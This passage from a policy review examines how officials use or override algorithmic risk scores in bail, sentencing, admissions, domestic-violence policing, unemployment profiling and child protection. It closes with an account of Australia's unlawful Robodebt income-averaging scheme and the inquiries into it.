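Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 points rather than 6. It also implies, oddly, that the judges detained safer people than they released. The study estimates that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, but 15.9% of those actually released did so. Since judges released 83% of defendants, only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct. This is possible, but the 14.7% is an extrapolation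 with a standard error of one point. If the true figure were 16.5%, about 19% of those detained would have committed misconduct, and the judges would have been detaining the riskier people.

The comparison with the algorithm depends less on extending the line, because at the lower scores at least one judge usually released everybody. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowing for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

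The judges may have had aims other than a low rate of misconduct. To allow for judges who cared mainly about serious crime, Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and the share became 91%. They also measured racial gaps in release between defendants with the same underlying risk. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others do not seem to have sacrificed accuracy for fairness. All the judges had seen the score, so the study can't show whether they would have decided better or worse without it.

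### What the better judges do differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them exactly, so Angelova and colleagues use a looser "high-skill" group of every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%. Some of these judges probably do worse than the algorithm, but the group's overall misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the other judges was 3.5 points above it.

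The two groups overrode the automated output about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so an agency that tracked only override rates could not have told them apart. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this could be chance because so many characteristics were tested.

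The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. If the judges had followed these predictable habits, both groups would have performed about equally, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model of their habits, while the others did worse because whatever else they took into account made their decisions less accurate.

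A survey of 28 of the judges gives some idea of what that was. The better group put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the other group put more on race. The better judges also ordered drug or alcohol conditions 9 percentage points more often and required money bail about 10 points less often. The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over four shifts after they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant, free before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The better group's rate did not fall, though the difference between the groups could still be chance.

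A court or agency could use such results to choose its reviewers, because a judge's record in the first half of the period predicted their record in the second half fairly well. But the analysis required about 600 cases per judge and an outcome for every person released, and it still did not produce reliable scores for individual judges.

### Recommendations and the cost of a mistake

Angelova and colleagues treat the reaction to violent crimes as an error of judgment. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests it could also be self-protection, because a lenient judge risks more blame when the public has just heard of such a crime. She studied Kentucky, where events separated a score from the recommendation based on it. Agencies usually introduce the two together.

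Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky could already learn whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. A new law that month recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the formula for the score stayed the same. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law took effect. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants for whom judges did not require money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

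A narrower comparison is between defendants just below and just above the high-risk boundary. Scores ran from 0 to 24, with high risk starting at 14, but judges were told only the risk level. A defendant with 13 points is almost as risky as one with 14, yet after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 came with a recommendation. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the boundary, partly because defendants above it were labeled "high risk". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is almost 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants with 14 points received lenient bail.

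The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change might have come from judges who had previously ignored it. To estimate how often judges had already used the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions for these marginal cases to the recommendation alone.

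Since most judges already had the information, Albright argues that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost them. In her model, a judge requires money when

*p*(detention) × *c*(detention) < *p*(misconduct) × *c*(misconduct)

The left side is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, multiplied by how bad that outcome is for the judge. The right side is the chance that a defendant released without paying commits misconduct, multiplied by the blame the judge would then face. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can share that blame with it, so the right side shrinks and the judge requires money from fewer people.

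Albright did not measure blame or judges' fear of it. Her results are strong evidence that a recommendation does more than convey information, but fear of blame is not the only possible explanation. Judges may have complied because the law told them what the legislature wanted. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), give some support to the idea that judges use risk scores as cover, but in the opposite direction, because those judges invoked the scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. A score may therefore give judges cover for whichever decision they already prefer.

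The same score could have supported a very different recommendation. Kentucky's cut-off of 14 points meant that 90% of defendants were recommended for leniency, although judges had been lenient with only about a third. The legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 to match existing practice. Albright's results suggest that adding the word "refuse" below a benefit claimant's risk score may affect decisions even if it gives staff no new information.

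### Effects that fade

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases and found that Kentucky's law significantly changed bail setting but only slightly increased releases. Many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would presumably have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

The change then faded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show how long the effect she measured lasted. The decline is hard to reconcile with her explanation, since a recommendation that shielded judges from blame in 2011 should still have done so in 2016. Perhaps judges learned that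 overriding it had few consequences for them. Kentucky also stopped using that version of the score in mid-2013.

Studies in Kentucky disagree about racial disparities. Stevenson found no effect on them, but Lee and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Albright, which found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened disparities in detention.

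Virginia's experience with sentencing was similar to Kentucky's. The state adopted risk scores in 2002, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In a 2019 version, they reported that high-scoring defendants received longer sentences and low-scoring ones shorter sentences, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

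Virginia's judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. These overrides look like errors if judged only by predicted reoffending, but many people think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. A sentencing judge may weigh that against the risk, which the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were not legally allowed to do. Stevenson and Doleac describe the overrides as a sign that judges had other objectives. When an official has this discretion, less accurate predictions alone do not show that the overrides were wrong.

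Neither state chose at random which judges would see a score. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on nine factors. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In *Man and Machine*, a non-exhaustive review of the research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An average effect can also be small because judges become stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others.

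### Two scores for the same applicant

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. If officials follow whichever score they see, that person's outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens at a highly selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions season. Its admissions readers, like many agency staff, have wide discretion in rationing something scarce.

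The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. Each model scored the 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of them. For each applicant, a random draw determined which score the readers saw. Where the scores differed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants whose readers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose readers saw the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance.

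Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary variation in the score hardly affected admissions, and they can rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But the university admits only 4% of these applicants, so the data are still compatible with an arbitrarily higher score raising an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Nearly three-quarters of the disagreements were also only one or two steps on the scale. Larger disagreements did not have consistently larger effects, which counts against strong deference to the score, but few applicants had them.

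Even if the score truly had no effect, that would not show that readers were checking it well. As Lee and colleagues point out, readers may have ignored the score, or used it but disregarded small differences. The university presented it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no recommendation or cut-off. Readers also had letters of recommendation that were not given to the models. And because the models were trained on the university's past decisions, experienced readers may have learned little new from the score. Kentucky's judges responded much more to an explicit recommendation, but the two settings differ in so many other ways that the wording alone can't explain the contrast.

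### Judges compared with child protection teams

Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. The Colorado child protection teams did better with a score than without one, and they seemed to do at least as well as the score alone. Part of the difference between these results comes from how researchers measured performance.

| | Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | Child protection teams, Colorado |
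|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One judge | About five social workers, by agreement |
| Main information beyond the score | Details of the charge, address, an officer's notes | The whole of the new allegation |
| What the score predicts | Missed court dates and new arrests | Removal to foster care |
| What researchers counted | Missed court dates and new arrests | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
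| Best-supported comparison | Judges with the score against the score alone | Teams with the score against teams without it |

The last row shows that the two main findings concern different questions. The judges, too, may have done better with the score than they would have without it.

The outcome measures also favoured the algorithm in the bail study and people in the Colorado study. Angelova and colleagues evaluated the bail algorithm on the events it was built to predict, whereas Grimon and Mills evaluated the Colorado score on harm to children, which it was not built to predict. A team that considered harm could therefore do better than the score without being any better at prediction than a judge.

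Of the differences between the settings, information has the most support as an explanation. The Colorado teams knew the allegation, which the score left out, whereas the bail algorithm already included the type of charge and the criminal record. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. They therefore had less information to add, and most of them used it badly. But the better judges' performance shows that useful additional facts existed, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

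Child protection staff can also recognise a bad score. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues that Lee and colleagues describe, hotline workers followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score misstated the risk. The finding doesn't show that their overrides did more good than harm.

Incentives explain less than they seem to, because judges and child protection teams both risk more blame for leaving a dangerous case alone than for intervening needlessly. However, a judge takes the blame alone and may have to win an election, while a team shares it. This could make judges more likely to react to the most recent bad case, but none of these studies measured blame in both settings.

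Neither study compared groups with people deciding alone, so the effect of deciding as a group is also a guess. A bad mood or an irrelevant detail is less likely to sway all five members of a group than one person, so discussion might remove some of the inconsistency that made the weaker judges do worse. It could also spread the first speaker's mistake to everyone else.

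## Override records and observation of caseworkers

Studies of outcomes can show that a score changed decisions, but they reveal little about how officials interpreted it. Agencies' override records give a closer view of the daily work and cover every case at almost no cost, but they contain only the disagreements that officials entered in the system. To learn about the rest, researchers have to interview staff or listen to them as they decide.

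### Domestic violence ratings in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to estimate the risk of further violence to women who report a partner or former partner. Police officers enter information from police and court records, forensic reports, interviews with the woman and what they know about both people's circumstances. A statistical model combines factors associated with repeat violence and returns one of five risk levels: not observed, low, medium, high or extreme. A second model updates the level as the case develops. The police have made nearly three million of these assessments, according to Sanz Gallardo in *AI that suggests solutions*.

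Each level has its own protection measures, from basic monitoring to intensive surveillance or a request for a court restraining order. An officer who raises a level therefore commits colleagues to more work, and lowering it withdraws protection.

Officers may change the level on their own judgment. The 95% rate of agreement that the EDPS treats with caution comes from an audit by the Eticas Foundation. If that rate had held since 2007, officers would have changed nearly 150,000 levels, enough to study whether the changes were good. Sanz Gallardo argues that the recommendation has in practice become a concealed decision. She points to heavy workloads, the fixed link between levels and measures, and anchoring, the tendency to judge everything against the first figure one sees. This is plausible, but her main evidence is the rate of agreement, which an accurate system would also produce.

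The strongest evidence against the ratings comes from killings of women who had been assessed. A 2024 New York Times investigation found that a judicial review had examined 98 such killings, and that in 55 of them (56%) the woman had a low or negligible rating. Sanz Gallardo writes that 55 of 247 women had such a rating, which would be 22%, but the Times, the original source of these figures, gave 247 as the total number killed since 2007.

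Neither percentage shows how well VioGén ranks risk, because that also depends on how many women receive each rating. If, for example, 90% of all women had a low or negligible rating and 56% of the killings occurred among them, a woman with a higher rating would face about seven times their risk. The ranking would then be informative even though most of the deaths followed low ratings. Police protection also complicates the comparison, because if the police guard a high-risk woman successfully, her rating later looks like a false alarm.

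In some of the killings, an officer might have added information the model lacked. Women may hide facts from the police because they are afraid, depend on the man's income or have an insecure immigration status, and the model then underestimates their risk. An officer in the room may notice that a woman is frightened to speak. A review of the 55 files could examine what the officer noticed, whether anyone considered a higher risk level and why the level stayed low.

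The ministry reformed the system in 2025 as VioGén 2. It abolished the lowest risk level, required officers to collect qualitative and contextual information in interviews, and introduced personalised protection plans and closer coordination between institutions. Sanz Gallardo sees this as an attempt to let officers use their own judgment again. But abolishing the lowest level protects women by changing the default, whether or not an officer thinks about the case. The new interviews could help officers recognise a wrong rating, but none of the changes makes it easier to correct one.

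### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Poland's profiling algorithm was much simpler than its reputation suggested. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) reconstructed it in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* from internal ministry documents. The ministry released some of these only after a court ruled that the formula was public information. The secrecy had misled even researchers, two of whom described the algorithm as artificial intelligence.

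The software scored each unemployed person on 24 questions. It filled in eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and an adviser answered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, with more points for answers that made the person seem harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return" to it. It then applied coefficients, compared the result with fixed boundaries and recommended one of three profiles.

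People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile I could get job placement and, where justified, a few other services. People in profile III had no duty to look for work, but they also had no access to the regular programmes, and the alternatives hardly existed in practice.

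The adviser had the final say but seldom changed the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which advisers overrode just under 1% of results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a figure below 4%, from an earlier study that also used ministry statistics. The difference may reflect the periods covered.

That does not mean the profiles were accurate. The ministry had adjusted the formula until it put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two, a split it chose for practical and economic reasons. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool failed basic methodological standards because it used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model. The ministry later changed the target to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others, and expected this to affect the classification of more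 than 10% of unemployed people. A single adjustment by the ministry could therefore move more people between profiles than all the advisers' overrides combined.

The targets also make it hard to say which overrides would have been correct. Polish law required a profile "appropriate" to the person's needs, but no one had established which needs belonged to which profile. An adviser who moved someone from profile III to profile II could only argue that profile II seemed fairer or more useful, whereas a caseworker who corrects Ana's income can point to her payslips.

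The government withdrew profiling in 2019 for a different reason. The Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) had ruled unanimously in 2018 that the rules were unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation listed the personal data to be used, which the statute should have done. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that moving the list into the statute would have fixed this defect without bringing the algorithm closer to the legal concept of individual needs.

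### Why Polish staff seldom intervened

Research on over-reliance has mostly looked for causes in how people think. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, used several kinds of evidence to study the conditions in which Polish advisers worked. She identifies four types of factor that shaped their oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Other research on the same system helps show how each could discourage an override.

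Policy gave advisers conflicting instructions. The ministry described profiling as advice but also wanted offices to make more uniform decisions, and every override makes decisions less uniform. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also lists electronic surveillance among the policy factors. Scarce funding probably mattered too. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any active help, such as training, so moving someone into profile II might only have let them apply for help that was unavailable.

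Advisers already had the excessive workloads that the EDPS describes, and the law required offices to set the profile immediately after registration. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decisions. Local governments ran the employment offices, so the ministry's policy reached advisers through local managers. Managers in different towns could therefore have different expectations of advisers using the same software.

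Professionalism is harder to observe in the records. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to contradict it openly. Some worked around it by choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that entering the answers required a lot of discretion, which no legal rules guided. An adviser who thought that profile III would harm someone could perhaps interpret a vague reply as willingness to retrain. The file would then show that the adviser had accepted the recommendation.

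The official rate therefore understates how often advisers influenced the result, though nobody knows by how much. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, advisers openly changed 30 profiles and steered the answers for another 70. The record would show a 3% override rate, but advisers would have changed 10% of the profiles. Nobody could review the hidden changes, whether they helped the person or reflected an adviser's prejudice.

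The software limited what an adviser could correct. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, in the plural, but the software accepted only one main reason from a fixed list. Another question counted willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, although Polish labour law requires a written one. Overriding one person's profile would not have changed either question for the next person. The formula was also hidden, so an adviser had little chance of seeing which answer had put someone in one profile rather than another.

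All four types of factor made acceptance more likely, so the low override rate cannot be attributed to any one of them. ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), summarising a seminar by Sztandar-Sztanderska, describes the staff as over-relying on the tool's advice. That conclusion is reasonable given the tool's faults, although no one can count the incorrect profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska proposes further safeguards because the conditions for meaningful supervision are so hard to create.

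### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

Child protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, treated a score differently. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings recorded soon after the county introduced its tool. The teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment but could see a score for only some of the reports, because the recordings were part of the county's randomised trial.

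A team spent about 12 minutes on an average report. It first went through the family's history, then read the new allegation and discussed whether to investigate. It was supposed to open the score only after forming a view. Like the other Colorado county's score, this one ran from 1 to 20, predicted removal within two years and did not use the new allegation. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, while those who scored 20 had a 35% chance.

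Staff welcomed scores that matched their decisions, calling them "nice" or saying that they sounded about right before moving on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone criticised such a score. Yet a family's history can influence both the team and the model, so staff could easily have missed a mistake that both made.

Scores in the middle of the range had little influence. Staff had to decide whether to investigate, and did not know which decision an 8 or a 12 supported. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score. The teams could have used these percentages to agree on a threshold, but they discussed only the score. A middling score may still be informative, for instance by indicating that a family with an alarming history is less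 unusual than it seems.

The longest discussions of the score followed a surprise. In one meeting a worker guessed that the score would be 8, learned that it was 15, checked the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". More often, staff explained why the tool must be wrong:

- They said that it gave too much weight to the past, so a family without a record would score low whatever had just happened.
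- They suspected that it overreacted to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking.
- They pointed out that it could not know the context, such as whether the person making the report was trustworthy or the family was already getting help.

The first and third explanations were partly right, because the score did leave out the allegation. Others were guesses. Staff expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them. The county had given everyone three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know what the scores meant. Workers who do not know what a model leaves out may correct for a factor it never included or fail to account for one it missed.

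Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team that had planned not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and reconsidered an injury that nobody could explain with certainty. In the second, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about leaving out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Both times, the score led staff to re-examine evidence they already had, and they changed their minds because of it.

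Across the reports, the score had no detectable association with the decision, but the estimate is imprecise. Calculated from the published coefficient and its standard error, the odds of investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 3 times the odds at a score of 1. The test also cannot isolate the effect of seeing the score, since teams that never saw it might have shown the same pattern. The transcripts are better evidence, though staff knew that researchers were recording them and may have defended their judgment more carefully than usual.

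The study did not follow the children afterwards, so it cannot show whether the teams were right to dismiss so many scores. In one meeting, a worker rejected a score of 19 partly because the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school. Those facts address the allegation but not the history that produced the score. Another team dismissed a 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's past problems. That is a better reason, although those problems might still raise the risk.

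Staff who had used a similar tool for years had some of the same concerns. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed hotline workers in Allegheny County. How much the workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about the case beyond the data, what they believed the tool could do, and pressure from the organisation. The workers also thought the tool's aim didn't match theirs, because it predicted events over a long period while they were deciding whether a child was safe now. So the doubts in Douglas County were probably not just a reaction to unfamiliar software. In Allegheny County, though, a worker who doubted a very high score needed a supervisor's approval to act on that doubt.

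### How workflow sets the cost of disagreeing

In Poland, advisers had to justify changing a profile but not accepting the recommendation. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the UK Home Office had a similar rule for a tool that recommends action on immigration cases. Officials had to write an explanation only when they rejected a recommendation.

A simple model shows how such a rule can affect an official who cares about getting the decision right. Let *q* be the chance that the output is wrong, *b* the value the official places on a correct decision, and *c* the cost of overriding in time, effort and possible blame. For a decision with two outcomes, the official overrides when

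(2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*)

If overriding an output is no burden, the official does it whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If the burden is equivalent to 40% of the value of a correct decision, the official overrides only when more than 70% sure that the output is wrong. Outputs with a 50% to 70% chance of being wrong then go through, even though overriding them would make decisions more accurate on average. The pressure not to override is greatest on officials with many files, because they can least spare five minutes of writing.

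There is a case for asking officials to explain overrides, since participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment who could freely adjust predictions did slightly worse as a result. Having to write a reason may prevent careless overrides, and the agency can learn from the reasons given. The Polish ministry, for example, analysed the reasons for changed profiles in 2014. But if officials must explain only overrides, the agency gets no explanations for accepted outputs, which made up more than nine in ten of the Polish decisions. An official can also accept a recommendation they doubt without recording that doubt.

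In Douglas County, agreeing with a surprising score took more work than dismissing it. The team had already reached a decision, so following the score meant reopening the discussion while other reports waited, whereas dismissing it took one remark about missing context. This order of work could explain part of the contrast with Poland, where the recommendation came with a default that staff had to argue against. It also matters that the Douglas County teams decided together and had a score without an explicit recommendation.

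Asking for a short reason on every decision would remove the difference in paperwork between accepting and overriding an output. But busy staff may soon paste in standard phrases, and the change would not stop a supervisor from questioning only the overrides. Agencies would have to look at how managers react as well as what staff must enter on screen.

### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose an office accepts 960 of 1,000 outputs. The system may be accurate, with little to correct. Reviewers may defer to it and miss its errors, or they may see the errors but fear the consequences of saying so. The override rate is 4% in all three situations. The table lists data that would help distinguish these explanations, assuming that only one applies.

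| Further data | Accurate system | Deference | Fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rework a random sample of accepted outputs | Few errors | Many errors | Many errors |
| Reviewers check test files with planted errors, without consequences for them | They find most errors | They miss many | They find most errors |
| Reviewers record a confidential view before and after seeing the output | Both views usually match the output | The view moves towards the output | The view still differs from the output they accept |
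| Randomly chosen offices drop the duty to justify overrides | Little change | Little change | More overrides |

The first test needs only a modest sample. Experts who reworked 200 accepted outputs without seeing the system's answers would find about 4 errors if 2% were wrong and about 40 if 20% were. The method suits calculations and summaries, but not predictions such as VioGén's, which have to be checked against later outcomes. For the Polish profiles, experts could say only which profile they would have chosen, so the agency would first have to find out how often the experts agreed with one another.

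If the agency stopped requiring reviewers to give reasons for overrides, it would remove both the effort of writing them and the exposure to blame. If overrides then rose, the agency could not tell which of the two had deterred reviewers. To find out, it could keep requiring written reasons in some offices but hide reviewers' names from managers. If overrides rose there too, fear of blame would be the more likely explanation.

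Large differences in override rates between offices with similar cases would suggest that local managers or habits matter more than the accuracy of the outputs. The direction of overrides in existing records could also suggest whether fear of blame influences reviewers. A Spanish officer who lowers a rating risks blame for a death, whereas one who raises it mainly uses up police time, so fear of blame should produce far more increases than decreases. In Douglas County, both changes were towards greater caution. Two cases are weak evidence, however, and a reviewer who did not fear blame might show the same pattern if the system often underestimated danger.

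These tests would reveal the Polish workarounds only if the software also kept each original answer that an adviser changed and the profile that answer would have produced. The agency could then count the hidden corrections. But advisers who knew that managers could read these records might stop making corrections, including those that helped the people they were advising.

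## Official inquiries into automated benefit decisions

An official inquiry with the power to demand emails, legal advice and testimony can find out whether a lawyer thought a system unlawful, or whether managers needed it to meet a savings target. Override records do not show this. An inquiry can also follow a complaint through the organisation and see who dismissed it. A trial like the one in Colorado measures how a score affects decisions, on the assumption that the agency may lawfully use it.

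Governments set up inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong. If an agency drops a plan because its lawyers object, or its caseworkers catch the errors in the first week, no inquiry follows. Inquiries therefore can't show how often human review fails, or whether offices that work well have the same weaknesses. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make early warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

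### Income averaging in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, to recover suspected overpayments of income support. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the computer divided a person's yearly employment income from tax records evenly between the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income. But Australian law bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight.

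Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses their job and claims benefit for the next 13, when they earn nothing. Their income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which they truthfully declared zero. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The person was entitled to the full A$600, but the averaged income reduces that to A$200. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,200, and the 10% penalty that Robodebt added makes it A$5,720.

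Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earned exactly A$1,000 every fortnight, but the wrong one for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on Robodebt writes in Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Robodebt's designers built into the formula the kind of error that Ana's late wages caused in a single month.

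### Checks that the department removed

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's overview of what changed. Officers used to review mismatches manually, taking on about 20,000 files a year and choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more precise pay records. The department might demand money only after these steps.

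Under Robodebt, the department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments and to rely on the tax figure unless the recipient disproved it. This moved the burden of proof from an agency that could compel employers to produce records to people who often had no payslips. The demands went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. Those who logged on and confirmed a correct yearly total received no warning that the system would then average it.

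Not responding also led to a debt. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people responded, and many former recipients had probably moved or stopped checking their online accounts. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

A compliance officer could have prevented the false debt in the example by asking the employer for fortnightly pay records. No officer did, because the predicted savings depended on not involving staff in the process. The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the department aimed to start as many cases in a week as it had usually handled in a year.

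Having officers handle the cases again would not have made the debts lawful, because the formula itself was unlawful. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff handled the cases but still used the tax figure to raise a debt when nobody replied. The department later hired many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but averaging continued.

### Warnings inside and outside the department

Several people with more authority than a compliance officer learned that averaging was unlawful or unreliable. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy, and the Department of Human Services ran it. The table draws on the overview reproduced by barnoldlaw.

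| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and said that no new law was needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and a national welfare body described debts that were plainly wrong | Ministers defended the scheme and criticised those who complained |
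| Several dates | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped raising debts solely on that basis in November |

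The tribunal members examined the evidence, had the power to overturn the debt and reached the right answer, as a human reviewer is supposed to do. But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them. The department could have appealed to a higher level to settle the question, but it chose to accept its losses in individual cases and keep using the formula.

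The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a wider view but depended on the departments for information. In 2017, DSS gave him new advice that supported averaging as a last resort, and held back the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. It then falsely claimed that changes to the scheme since 2014 had dealt with the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

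Other outside reviewers had too little time or no effect. The government's Digital Transformation Agency had four days for a review it had expected to take four weeks, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The agency asked that nobody present its involvement as an endorsement. The department also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

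### Findings and compensation after Robodebt

In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the NACC agreed to investigate only after a former High Court judge had reconsidered the referrals, and it heard the evidence in private.

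The National Anti-Corruption Commission announced in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager in the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled DSS officers during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in 2015 and later became prime minister.

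These findings rest on the balance of probabilities. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt and key admissions made during the investigation were inadmissible in criminal court.

In 2020, the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel unpaid debts. That November, it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. In 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts. Both figures exceed the A$1.7 billion the whole package was meant to save.

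A court approved the later settlement in June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people are due to share the compensation, and the government plans to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the class action is still disputing its own payout and went to an appeals court in August (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

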